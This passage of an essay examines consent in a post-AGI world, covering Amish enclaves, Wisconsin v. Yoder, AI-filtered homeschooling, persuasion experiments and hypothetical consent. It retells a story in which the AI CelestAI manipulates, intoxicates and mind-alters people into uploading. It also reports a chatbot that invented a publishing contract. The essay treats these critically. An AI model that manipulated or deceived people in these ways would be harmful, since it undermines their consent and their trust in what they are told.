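Enclaves would greatly reduce compulsion, but they can't eliminate it. For example, someone has to keep outsiders away from North Sentinel, including fishermen who would like to work in its waters. That is a small restriction because the sea is large, but reserving the whole Earth for ordinary life would be a much bigger one. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave. The author thought this a plausible bargain, though an unnecessary one if their neighbours didn't mind. Another comment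 notes that someone could want to be a cyborg and also care deeply about living near the historical Earth. A law that made her leave would take away her home to protect other people's way of life.

Enclave members also live under local rules they may dislike. Humanitas summarises Kelly's view that Amish decisions about technology are communal rather than individual. A young man who wants a car can't have one and stay Amish. On Nozick's analysis, his community isn't coercing him if it only refuses his company, but the prospect of losing his family may leave him with no acceptable alternative to obeying. In a world of enclaves, some people would escape AGI but live under the authority of a bishop or a village council.

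National laws would still apply too. The Amish pay income tax, and the ban on machines that can make plagues would have to cover their workshops. The abundance argument works only for differences that affect no one except the people who choose them, and for harms that others can easily absorb, so it doesn't extend to such weapons.

Giving the dairy farmer what she wants could also mean forcing other people to live in a particular way. She might want to get up at five, milk her cows and never speak to a machine. Other people can respect that by leaving her alone, and perhaps by making sure she can keep her land. But she might also want the shop to stay open, the vet to go on making visits and her sons to take over the herd. A right to keep the village unchanged would let her overrule the other people who live there, who have as much right to change their habits as she has to keep hers.

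She could look for people who want the same kind of village. If one person in a million did, there would be 8,000 of them worldwide, enough to fill sixteen villages of 500 people. They would have to move, agree on a language and choose which year's way of life to keep, and any of them could leave later. This might suit someone who misses village life in general, but if she misses her own village, with her sister across the road, and her sister wants to live to 300 and see Saturn, a new village wouldn't help much.

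## Children raised in closed communities

Adults who move to an old-fashioned village know what they are leaving, but their children won't. A girl raised there learns her language, religion and idea of a normal day from people who chose the village before she was born.

Requiring everyone's voluntary consent gives no guidance about a child born in a closed village, because a baby can't agree to any upbringing, including an ordinary one. Asking her at 30 is of limited help, because she may be glad she grew up in the village but would probably have been glad of a city upbringing if she'd had one instead. A government has to either let her parents decide what she may know or overrule them.

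### A homeschool in the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AGI could make this conflict much worse. In his essay *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025), he assumes away four obstacles to a good future:

1. AIs don't seize power, and they do roughly what people want.
2. No individual or small group uses AI to take control, so power stays spread among people much as it is now.
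3. Governments share the gains from AI, so nobody has to work to survive.
4. Governments neither require every AI to show its users other points of view nor give people complete freedom to seal themselves off. They muddle through with something like current norms.

Even then, Shlegeris expects the outside world to become frightening. AIs could produce media and test which provocative ideas catch on, so culture would change faster. Cheap AI labour would also make almost everyone worth manipulating. Suppose it takes 500 hours to study someone well enough to trick her out of her savings. At £40 an hour that costs £20,000, which is worth spending only on rich targets. If an AI could do the same work for £2, it would be worth spending on almost anyone. Shlegeris imagines that anyone who flirts with you might be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing. Parents would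 have good reason to want to protect their children from this.

AI would also make it easier for parents to shield their children from outside ideas. Religious parents who homeschool currently have to check books, read their children's messages and find like-minded families, and they often settle for worse materials. An AI could write the children thousands of novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, teach calculus superbly while leaving evolution out of the curriculum, and watch everything they see online. Children raised in isolation may now lack the qualifications and contacts they need to earn a living outside the community, but this would matter little if nobody had to work.

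Finally, people might live much longer. Cultures change partly because old people die and young people with other ideas replace them. If nobody dies of old age, the church elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. But long life alone wouldn't keep them in charge. If couples have four children each, the elders' children will outnumber them two to one, so the elders would need either rules that keep them in office or children who agree with them.

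Some of Shlegeris's friends expect people to become more open-minded once they have time and good advice. He thinks his friends wrongly assume that everyone thinks as they do. Most people, he argues, care more about a belief at the core of their identity than about a principle like "believe what you would believe if you knew more". If an AI told a devout Christian that her faith was unfounded, she would switch to one that disagreed. In his example, a pastor asks an AI what contact with AI will do to his congregation. The AI replies that members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends content filters and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt.

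Shlegeris isn't confident in this forecast, and he offers no data on how many parents would use such filters. He acknowledges that the closed communities might be an irrelevant minority, though he would still find that sad. But a small community could grow quickly if fewer of its children left. If couples have four children and half of them leave, each generation is the same size as the last. If filters reduced the share who leave to one in twenty, each generation would be 1.9 times as large as the last, and 1,000 people would become about 600,000 after ten generations.

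### Allowing it, or insisting on the facts

One reply to Shlegeris is that a free society should allow such schools. A family that believes the Earth is less than ten thousand years old does its neighbours little harm. Parents have always taught their children religions that can't all be true, and a state with the power to correct those beliefs could also use that power to spread its own errors. William Galston argues that being able to raise your children according to your deepest commitments is an essential part of freedom.

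Another reply is that children have a right to the facts. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in a 1997 lecture that parents have no right to limit what their children can know, and that society should no more let them teach the literal truth of the Bible than let them knock their children's teeth out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a milder proposal in 2006. He would require all children, including those taught at home, to learn basic facts about the world's religions, but would also let parents teach whatever creed they liked.

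Dennett's proposal restricts what parents may hide but not what they may teach. That distinction mattered less in 1997, when a child whose parents taught her that the Earth was young could still find a geology book in the library. An AI that chose everything she read could keep such books from her until she was 18.

### Three Amish families in Wisconsin

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a milder form of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers from Amish churches stopped sending their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. Their lawyer suggested a compromise that Pennsylvania already used, in which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent rejected it as not "substantially equivalent"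 to ordinary school. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

The Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to practise one's religion protected the parents. It accepted that the state has a strong interest in education, but thought one or two more years of school would do little for these children and could seriously endanger Amish religious life.

The court relied on evidence that Wisconsin mostly left unchallenged. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could harm the children psychologically and would ultimately destroy the Amish community as it then existed. One of his studies indicated that Amish eighth-graders did about as well in basic skills as other children. Donald Erickson, an education expert, called Amish learning-by-doing an "ideal system" for preparing children for Amish adulthood. None of the Amish in Green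 County, where the families lived, was unemployed or known to have committed a crime or received public assistance.

Erickson's praise is less relevant to a child who wants a different adult life. Wisconsin argued that some children would leave the community badly prepared for life outside it. The majority called this speculative and said there was no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. But Justice White, who joined the majority, cited Hostetler's own testimony that many had left. Justice Douglas cited one Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its members and reports of losses of up to 50% elsewhere. The majority expected employers to value the farm skills and hard work of those who left. Employers might not value them after AGI, though people who left with a guaranteed income would have less need of a job.

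The ruling protects less than parents in Shlegeris's scenario would want. All three children had completed eight years of public school, and White wrote that the case would have been very different if the families had refused all schooling. The court also said that the same protection would not extend to someone who rejected modern values for personal or philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond. The dairy farmer who just prefers her old life therefore couldn't use the ruling to keep her sons out of school.

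Douglas dissented in part because the court had weighed the interests of the parents and the state without asking what the children wanted. He wrote that a child who hoped to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition. He agreed with the result for Jonas Yoder, since Frieda had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, but nobody had asked Barbara or Vernon. Douglas thought it would be practical to ask every school-age Amish child in the state, because a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

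The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nothing suggested the children wanted to stay in school. It left open what should happen if a child did want to stay. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as showing what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied the right to decide on her own education. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, but Barbara never testified, so nobody knows whether she would have chosen differently.

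A hearing like the one Douglas wanted helps a child who already disagrees with her parents. But if an AI had filtered everything a child had ever read, she might sincerely tell the judge that she didn't want to learn anything else.

Canopy Forum's *Yoder's Rumspringa* (2026) reports that many critics still think the *Yoder* decision gives parents too much control. For decades, lower courts mostly treated it as a special case about the Amish. In June 2025, the Supreme Court said the principle in *Yoder* applies generally, in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a case about religious parents' objections to LGBTQ-inclusive lessons. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, argues that the court revived only part of the decision and ignored its concern for children who might later want to leave. If courts continue in this direction, parents who want AI filters may have a stronger legal position than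 they would have had in 1972.

### An open future

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they are old enough to use them. Cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the pavement, even though she can't walk yet. In the same way, parents might violate a ten-year-old's future right to choose her own religion or career. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future.

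It is less clear how open the future must be. Feinberg wrote that education should give a child "as many open opportunities as possible". Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, uses two examples to show that this standard is too demanding. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, so she can never join that church, which admits only people baptised as infants. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Both parents close off some opportunities, but neither seems to violate their child's rights.

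A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but someone must then decide which options matter. Millum points out that Feinberg's argument can't settle this, because it starts from adult rights that protect all options equally. A court could instead ask what is best for the child, but the two sides may disagree about that, as they did in *Yoder*. The state claimed that its law served the children's interests, while the parents believed that high school would endanger their salvation.

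Another objection is that no upbringing is neutral. Parents have to speak some language, tell some stories and punish some behaviour. Parents who take their daughter to a different place of worship every week teach her that religion is something to sample, and she will never know what it is like to grow up in one religion. Feinberg thought parents should follow a child's natural inclinations where they could. Millum replies that a lazy child still benefits from exercise, and that most people would criticise parents who left a child to work out her own morals.

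Millum also notes that adults have no general right to be free from influence. For example, nobody wrongs a whisky drinker by explaining that alcohol increases the risk of cancer. Influencing a child's preferences therefore can't, by itself, violate a right she will have as an adult. But parents do wrong a child if they brainwash her until she can't think for herself, because they damage her ability to choose.

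There may be reason to limit AI tutors whether or not they are neutral. Parents could have a tutor argue for their religion as well as it can. But if it answered every doubt within a second for 15 years, a child might never learn to think through a doubt by herself. Nobody has raised a child this way, so it is too early to say whether she would fail to develop that ability or just become unusually good at defending her faith.

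### Who is able to leave

Liberals who tolerate strict communities usually do so on the condition that members are free to leave. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in a 2002 article that this freedom is weakest for those who need it most. In many traditional groups, she argued, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and with less say, and learn from childhood to put other people's wishes first. A woman with strong reasons to leave may therefore have no money or qualifications, and may be unable to imagine living any other way. She also has less influence if she stays, because leaders have less reason to listen to someone who can't leave.

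Okin's argument also applies to boys when they are the ones who go without useful schooling. Rothschild describes New York's Hasidic community, a strictly observant Jewish group, where the state has for years tolerated schools that deny children, especially boys, a basic secular education. The New York Times reported in 2022 that more than 1,000 students at one Hasidic boys' school took state reading and maths tests in 2019, and all of them failed.

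A parent who leaves can also lose custody of her children. Rothschild finds that New York courts have given custody to Hasidic parents over former Hasidic ones, and have ordered the children to stay in Hasidic schools. Judges have also told a parent who left to follow the school's religious rules at home. Leaving will always bring some hardship, so Rothschild argues only for a right not to face prohibitive hardship, and admits it is hard to say which hardships are too great.

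Filters would make staying even weaker evidence of consent, because members might stay only because they had never heard of anywhere else.

### One girl under three rules

Suppose Leah is eight and lives in a religious settlement of 500 people. Her AI tutor teaches her mathematics very well, but it also tells her the Earth is 6,000 years old, reads her messages and never mentions that people leave the settlement. She would want to study fossils if she knew about them.

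| Rule | Who faces compulsion | What they must do | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parental control | Leah | Live where her parents say and learn only what they allow | The police and courts that already return runaway children |
| A required minimum of outside knowledge | Her parents, the tutor's makers and Leah | Parents must permit certain lessons, the makers must not block them, and Leah must attend | Tests, meetings with outsiders and inspection of the software |
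| A guaranteed chance to leave at 18 | Her parents, the settlement's leaders and taxpayers | Let an outsider speak to her alone, let her go, and pay for her new start | A record of every birth, and protection against reprisals |

Full parental control still involves compulsion, even though the government issues no new orders. If Leah runs away at 13, the police will bring her back. And if her father loses his faith and her mother doesn't, a judge will have to choose whose control counts, because the rule doesn't cover disagreements between parents.

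*The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that custodial parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think. A required minimum would put that view into practice. It would be a large change in the United States, where most states don't require homeschooled children to be assessed on specific topics, according to an article quoted in a reader's comment on *Childhood and Education #9*.

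Tests would be a weak check on Leah's tutor. It could train her to write in the exam that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old while telling her that this is only what outsiders believe. Two hours a week with a human teacher from outside might work better. Ten years of this, at 40 weeks a year, would be 800 hours, or less than 2% of her waking life. She would at least learn that other people live differently, though the tutor would have the rest of the time to explain it away.

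The government could also forbid companies to sell AI tutors that deny basic facts or hide how to contact outsiders. As with limits on chips, the ban would be fairly easy to enforce against a few large companies, but enforcing it could mean searching homes if parents ran their own AI. Governments sometimes use considerable force even now. In 2013 German authorities took four children from their parents, who had refused to send them to school, and kept them for three weeks. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that this had not violated the family's rights.

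A guaranteed chance to leave at 18 interferes least with Leah's parents, but the better the filter had worked, the less this would help her. Her tutor could spend years warning her that a stranger would come on her eighteenth birthday to tempt her. Amish teenagers have a period called rumspringa, when many get more freedom before they decide whether to be baptised, but they have seen cars and shops all their lives. A government could make Leah spend a year outside the community, but it would then be compelling her too, and she might hate it.

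The offer would be worth more if Leah already had some practical knowledge, such as that she may leave, where she could go, how to use money and how to read the language spoken outside. There is a stronger case for making her parents allow lessons in these things than lessons on the age of the Earth, because without practical knowledge her right to leave would be nearly useless. Practical lessons would also give officials less scope to impose their own beliefs. She might then reach 18 without having heard of fossils, but she would know how to go and find out about them. If people live for centuries, the government could repeat the offer every few years, in case fear makes her refuse the first time.

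## Consent shaped by persuasion or presumed on people's behalf

A government that offers Leah a way out every few years gives her more chances to change her mind, but repeating an offer can also wear someone down. Suppose an AI tries to persuade a woman to accept a permanent change, and asks again every month until she agrees. If each conversation has a 1% chance of getting a yes, the chance that she is still refusing after 20 years is 0.99^240, or about 9%.

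If the AI did this to everybody, nearly everyone would eventually agree, and it would have forced no one. But agreement is poor evidence that a change is acceptable if whoever wanted the change also produced the agreement. A machine's calculation that people would have agreed, when nobody actually did, is no better evidence.

### An AI that needs a yes

In Iceman's 2012 online story *Friendship is Optimal*, an AI needs people's consent and becomes extremely good at getting it. According to the story's page on TV Tropes, a fan-written guide, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its My Little Pony cartoon, and the studio's head, Hanna, builds an AI called CelestAI to run it. CelestAI's only goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It invents a way to upload people, which destroys their bodies and runs their minds as ponies in the game. It may not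 upload anyone without their spoken or written consent, and it may not directly coerce anyone.

The rule does not require people to be sober or to understand what they are agreeing to. Lars, who has gone along with the uploading business for the money, gets drunk on one virtual beer, and the story hints that CelestAI has injected alcohol into his blood. He agrees to upload and becomes a pony called Hoppy Times.

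CelestAI's success also makes it harder to refuse. As people leave for the game, nobody does the dull but essential jobs they used to do, and Lars's money keeps losing value. Nearly everyone eventually agrees. One man refuses until he dies, and CelestAI then takes the planet apart to build more computers. The outcome is a catastrophe for humanity if the ponies are only copies of people who died, but perhaps not if they are the same people. It is certainly a catastrophe for the alien civilisations that CelestAI later destroys because they don't fit its definition of "human".

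Iceman later argued, in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), that real AI had turned out differently, since image generators had no part that made and compared plans, and GPT-4 gave fairly good answers about what people want. The point about planning matters less now that AI agents carry out long plans. GPT-4's answers are only partly reassuring, because CelestAI also understands people very well and uses that knowledge to manipulate them.

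The story helps separate kinds of influence that a rule about consent might treat alike. If CelestAI tells a dying woman that uploading will destroy her body and end her illness, it is informing her, and she can use the facts however she likes. If it picks out the facts that favour uploading and argues from them, it is persuading her, but she can still weigh the argument and reject it.

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on a definition of it as influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. CelestAI does this to David, a lonely student, by telling him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of "bad boys". CelestAI makes this claim because it will sway him, whether or not it is true.

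Altering someone's values also alters the standards they judge by. Lars hates his first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the alteration, and realises that it has just done so. CelestAI then alters his mind at his request.

A person can have good reasons to alter her own desires. If a smoker who had wanted to quit for years took a drug that removed her craving, few people would doubt her consent. Lars, by contrast, wanted to change only because CelestAI had left him miserable until he asked.

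Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation because the same true sentence can do either. One test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew why the speaker had chosen it. A surgeon can say, "I'm telling you this because I think you should have the operation," and still persuade the patient. CelestAI's appeal to David would probably fail if it told him that it had brought up his love life because lonely people upload sooner. The test isn't perfect, since people still buy shampoo because of a catchy tune even when they know what the tune is for.

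### AI against debating champions

CelestAI is fictional, but AI can already out-persuade very skilled people in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers are at the UK AI Security Institute.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

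| Human persuaders | How many | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the original 56 came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

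The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. These findings matter more for consent than the size of the AI's lead. Someone who changes her mind after hearing 37 claims in 15 minutes has had little chance to check any of them, even if nobody meant to deceive her.

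The fourth experiment tested whether people would give money. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6p, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The participants were paid online survey-takers, the persuaders were strangers to them, and a pound is not much to lose. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations after about four and a half months. But these conversations were short, whereas CelestAI can talk to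 someone every day for years. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

### Wants that a machine helped to create

An AI that talks to someone for years may give them new wants. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but that evidence is weak if the same system shapes the choices and then supplies what people choose.

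Suppose a man most wants to see his friends twice a week, and he manages it in half of all weeks. An AI companion gradually leads him to prefer talking to it, which he can do whenever he likes, and he no longer sees his friends. If we measure his life by how often he gets what he wants, it is now twice as good, because he always gets it instead of half the time, and he might agree.

Ruan would judge an AI system by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, and would set some minimum levels, so that gains elsewhere couldn't make up for falling below them. By this standard, the man's loss of his friends could count against the companion even though he no longer misses them. But someone has to decide what counts as flourishing, and if the man says he is content, he may resent an economist telling him otherwise.

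Ji is more concerned with large decisions that change a person and are hard to undo. Following the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Ji says a person opts when she faces such a decision and makes it her own. She converts when something pushes her into a new outlook, and she drifts when she takes small steps without noticing that they commit her. The "illusion of opting" occurs when AI leads someone to convert or drift but she thinks she has opted.

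In one of Ji's examples, a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems found a chatbot that was always available to praise them. Over several months, it promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to sign it with an agent, who did not exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office to ask for an explanation.

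The guard could at least discover that the contract was false. Someone whose AI has ranked 40 careers for her may never learn about the one it left out, so having many options does not guarantee a real choice. Ji wants AI systems to state that they can't predict what a life will mean to the person who lives it, and to account for the greater risk that people with little money and no other advisers take when they follow a recommendation. Ji also wants institutions to offer people second chances when a path that AI recommended goes wrong.

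Ji makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how common the illusion is. As Ji accepts, teachers, parents and films have always shaped people's ambitions too, so influence from others can't be enough to discredit a choice. It matters more whether the person choosing had access to other views and could return to their old life, which an upload whose body no longer exists can't do.

### What people would want if they knew more

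Because it is so easy to distort what people agree to, an AI might instead act on what they would agree to under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His first example is a man who can choose one of two boxes and picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. You know the diamond is in box B, so giving him B would get him what he wants even though he asked for A.

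Yudkowsky proposed doing something like this for all of humanity:

1. The AI predicts what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, and were more like the person she wishes she were.
2. It also allows for how people's wishes would change if they had spent longer growing up together.
3. It looks for wishes that most people would then share, and for how certain its predictions are.
4. It acts only where the predicted wishes agree strongly enough. It needs more agreement to steer the world towards one particular future than to prevent something.

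He also considered letting one human look at the predicted result and veto it.

Acting on an AI's prediction of what people would want if they were wiser replaces actual consent with hypothetical consent. Suppose the AI predicts that 90% of people would want everyone to stop ageing. The other 10%, about 800 million people, would still object even after reflection. The 90% may also include many people who object today and whom nobody has asked.

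The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. Suppose that on Monday, when he didn't know what his painting was worth, he would have sold it to you for $100. On Tuesday he finds out it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle you to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". He was criticising John Rawls, who had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Dworkin accepted that such a thought experiment can point to good reasons for a principle, but he argued that those reasons then justify the principle and the imagined agreement adds nothing.

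Dworkin would have sold the painting because he knew too little, whereas Yudkowsky imagines people who know more. But better information does not solve the problem. A surgeon may be sure that a Jehovah's Witness would accept a blood transfusion if she gave up her religion, and may even be right that it is false. The surgeon still must not give her blood if she is a competent adult and refuses it.

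On the other hand, an AI that considered only what people say could fail them badly. Mill argued that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back without violating his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Doctors treat unconscious patients for a similar reason. Babies and people not yet born can't say what they want, so anyone who cares about their wishes has to guess.

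Hypothetical consent is most convincing when the person has not refused and nobody can ask her in time. It is much less convincing when it overrules an informed refusal. Mill, for example, thought that a man who knew a bridge was dangerous should normally be free to risk crossing it.

Hypothetical consent can also be a check on actual consent. Lars was drunk when he agreed to upload, and if he would have refused when sober and well informed, his agreement shouldn't count. An AI could predict what people would decide under those conditions and turn down those who accept too easily, while still never uploading anyone who says no.

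### Choices that change the chooser

A prediction of what someone would want also has to specify what she has lived through, because some experiences change people's values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all love it, but they say you can't understand what it's like until you try. Becoming a vampire would also change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

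Suppose a woman rates her present life at 60 out of 100 and life as an upload at 20. After uploading, she would rate life as an upload at 90 and her old life at 30. By her present values she should refuse, but if she accepts, she will be glad she did. More facts wouldn't settle which set of values should decide. Paul suggests that she can choose according to whether she wants to find out who she would become, a preference she can have now without knowing what she will discover.

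This seems a reasonable basis for having a child, and people can validly decide to become parents without knowing how it will change them. But babies aren't designed to make their mothers enjoy motherhood, whereas a company that sells uploading could design the uploads' surroundings, or their minds, so that they rate their lives at 90. The ratings would then mainly show that the design had worked.

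Paul's problem also makes Yudkowsky's method less certain. The AI might predict that a nun would want children if it imagined her as a mother, but silence if it imagined her after ten more years in the convent. Both versions of her know more than she does now. Yudkowsky says the AI should hold back when its predictions diverge like this. That is prudent, but the AI may then have little guidance to offer on the choices that would change people most.

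### One generation deciding for the rest

Future people can't consent to the values they inherit. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis worried that science would eventually let one generation decide what all later generations would value. A few hundred "conditioners" would make that decision, and humanity's power over nature would give them power over everyone born later, even if those people inherited wonderful machines.

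Lewis accepted teaching children values but distinguished it from conditioning them. He thought a Roman father who told his son it was noble to die for one's country, and believed it, was passing on a standard that bound them both. If the father didn't believe it but found it useful for boys to, he was only conditioning his son. Lewis compared the first father to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper. He believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and thought that without it the conditioners would have only their own impulses to guide them.

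Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, thinks AGI could put people alive today in something like the conditioners' position. Yudkowsky's method wouldn't avoid this, because it would rely on the present generation's preferences. A worldwide vote wouldn't avoid it either. If each of the next thousand generations had 100 billion people, today's 8 billion would be fewer than one in 10,000 of those who had to live with the result.

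Carlsmith accepts that Lewis's worry is serious if an objective morality exists, since conditioners who didn't believe in it might lose sight of it. But he thinks Lewis never properly considers that there may be no objective morality. He argues that people who see their values as their own, rather than as part of the universe, can still care about other people's freedom and refuse to brainwash anyone. On his view, giving up belief in objective morality therefore doesn't make every attempt to shape the future tyrannical.

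People who build an AI can't easily avoid choosing its values. They give it some values even if only by carelessness, and careless choices could kill everyone. Parents also influence their children whatever they do. The worst thing Lewis's conditioners could do is make their work impossible for anyone to undo. But people who shape their successors' values can leave them able to revise those values, as Lewis's grown birds teach young ones to fly away. They can preserve books that disagree with them and avoid engineering minds that are unable to doubt.

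### An offer of uploading

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, describes a vision of success in which humanity deliberately divides itself. A tax on computing pays for a very generous welfare system. People may upload themselves, or merge with machines and leave the planet, or stay on Earth as they are. This sounds much fairer than CelestAI's offer, but whether a particular person's agreement counted would depend on the details. The preceding cases suggest six conditions:

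1. She knows the important facts, including which ones nobody knows.
2. She would have an acceptable life if she refused, or at least whoever makes the offer has not made refusing worse.
3. She can get advice from someone who gains nothing if she agrees.
4. Nobody has altered her mind or arranged her circumstances to get a yes.
5. She agrees more than once, with a long break from persuasion in between.
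6. She can try the change or undo it. If she can't, the other conditions should be stricter.

The table applies them to Lars, to the old man in the earlier example whose pension buys less each year, and to a healthy woman in a divided world like the one Clark describes.

| Condition | Lars | The pensioner | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No, he is drunk | Perhaps, if the company is honest | Yes, if she knows that uploading might kill her |
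| An acceptable refusal | Less and less, because of CelestAI | No | Yes, while life on Earth stays good |
| Independent advice | No | Only if someone pays for it | Yes, if her adviser isn't the AI that runs the uploads |
| No tampering | No | Yes, unless the company drove up his costs | Yes, if nobody has spent years working on her |
| Repeated agreement | No | Unlikely if he is hungry | Yes, if the law requires a wait |
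| A trial or a way back | No | No | No |

Lars's agreement clearly doesn't count. The pensioner's is doubtful because he agreed out of need, and the obvious remedy is to raise his pension before asking him again.

The second condition has to allow for people who are dying. A woman with untreatable cancer has no acceptable alternative to uploading, but doctors accept consent to risky surgery from patients in the same position. Her disease limits her options. If the company withheld a cure so that she would upload, the company would be limiting them, like Zimmerman's employer, who stops anyone from building a boat and then offers the stranded man a job.

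A waiting period could do a lot to satisfy the fifth condition. If the results of the persuasion experiments applied here, ten months without contact would undo most of one conversation's effect. A single break would help less against an AI that could start persuading again the next day, so a refusal should also stop further offers until the person asks for one.

The healthy woman meets the first five conditions if her society is careful, but she can't try uploading first. Happy uploads can't tell her whether she would survive, because even a mere copy of her would remember her childhood and sincerely claim to be her. If a scan left her body unharmed, she could talk to the copy, but it would be someone else, and she still wouldn't know what would happen to her if her body were destroyed. So she would have to agree to a risk that nobody can measure. People may validly take such risks, as the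 first patients to receive a new kind of transplant do, provided nobody presents the hope of survival as a fact.

Even if everyone who uploaded had given valid consent, their leaving could still put pressure on those who stayed, just as some of the bank's customers lost their counters because others switched to its AI assistant. For staying to remain a real choice, somebody would have to keep running the hospitals, or send machines to do it, for as long as anyone wanted to stay.
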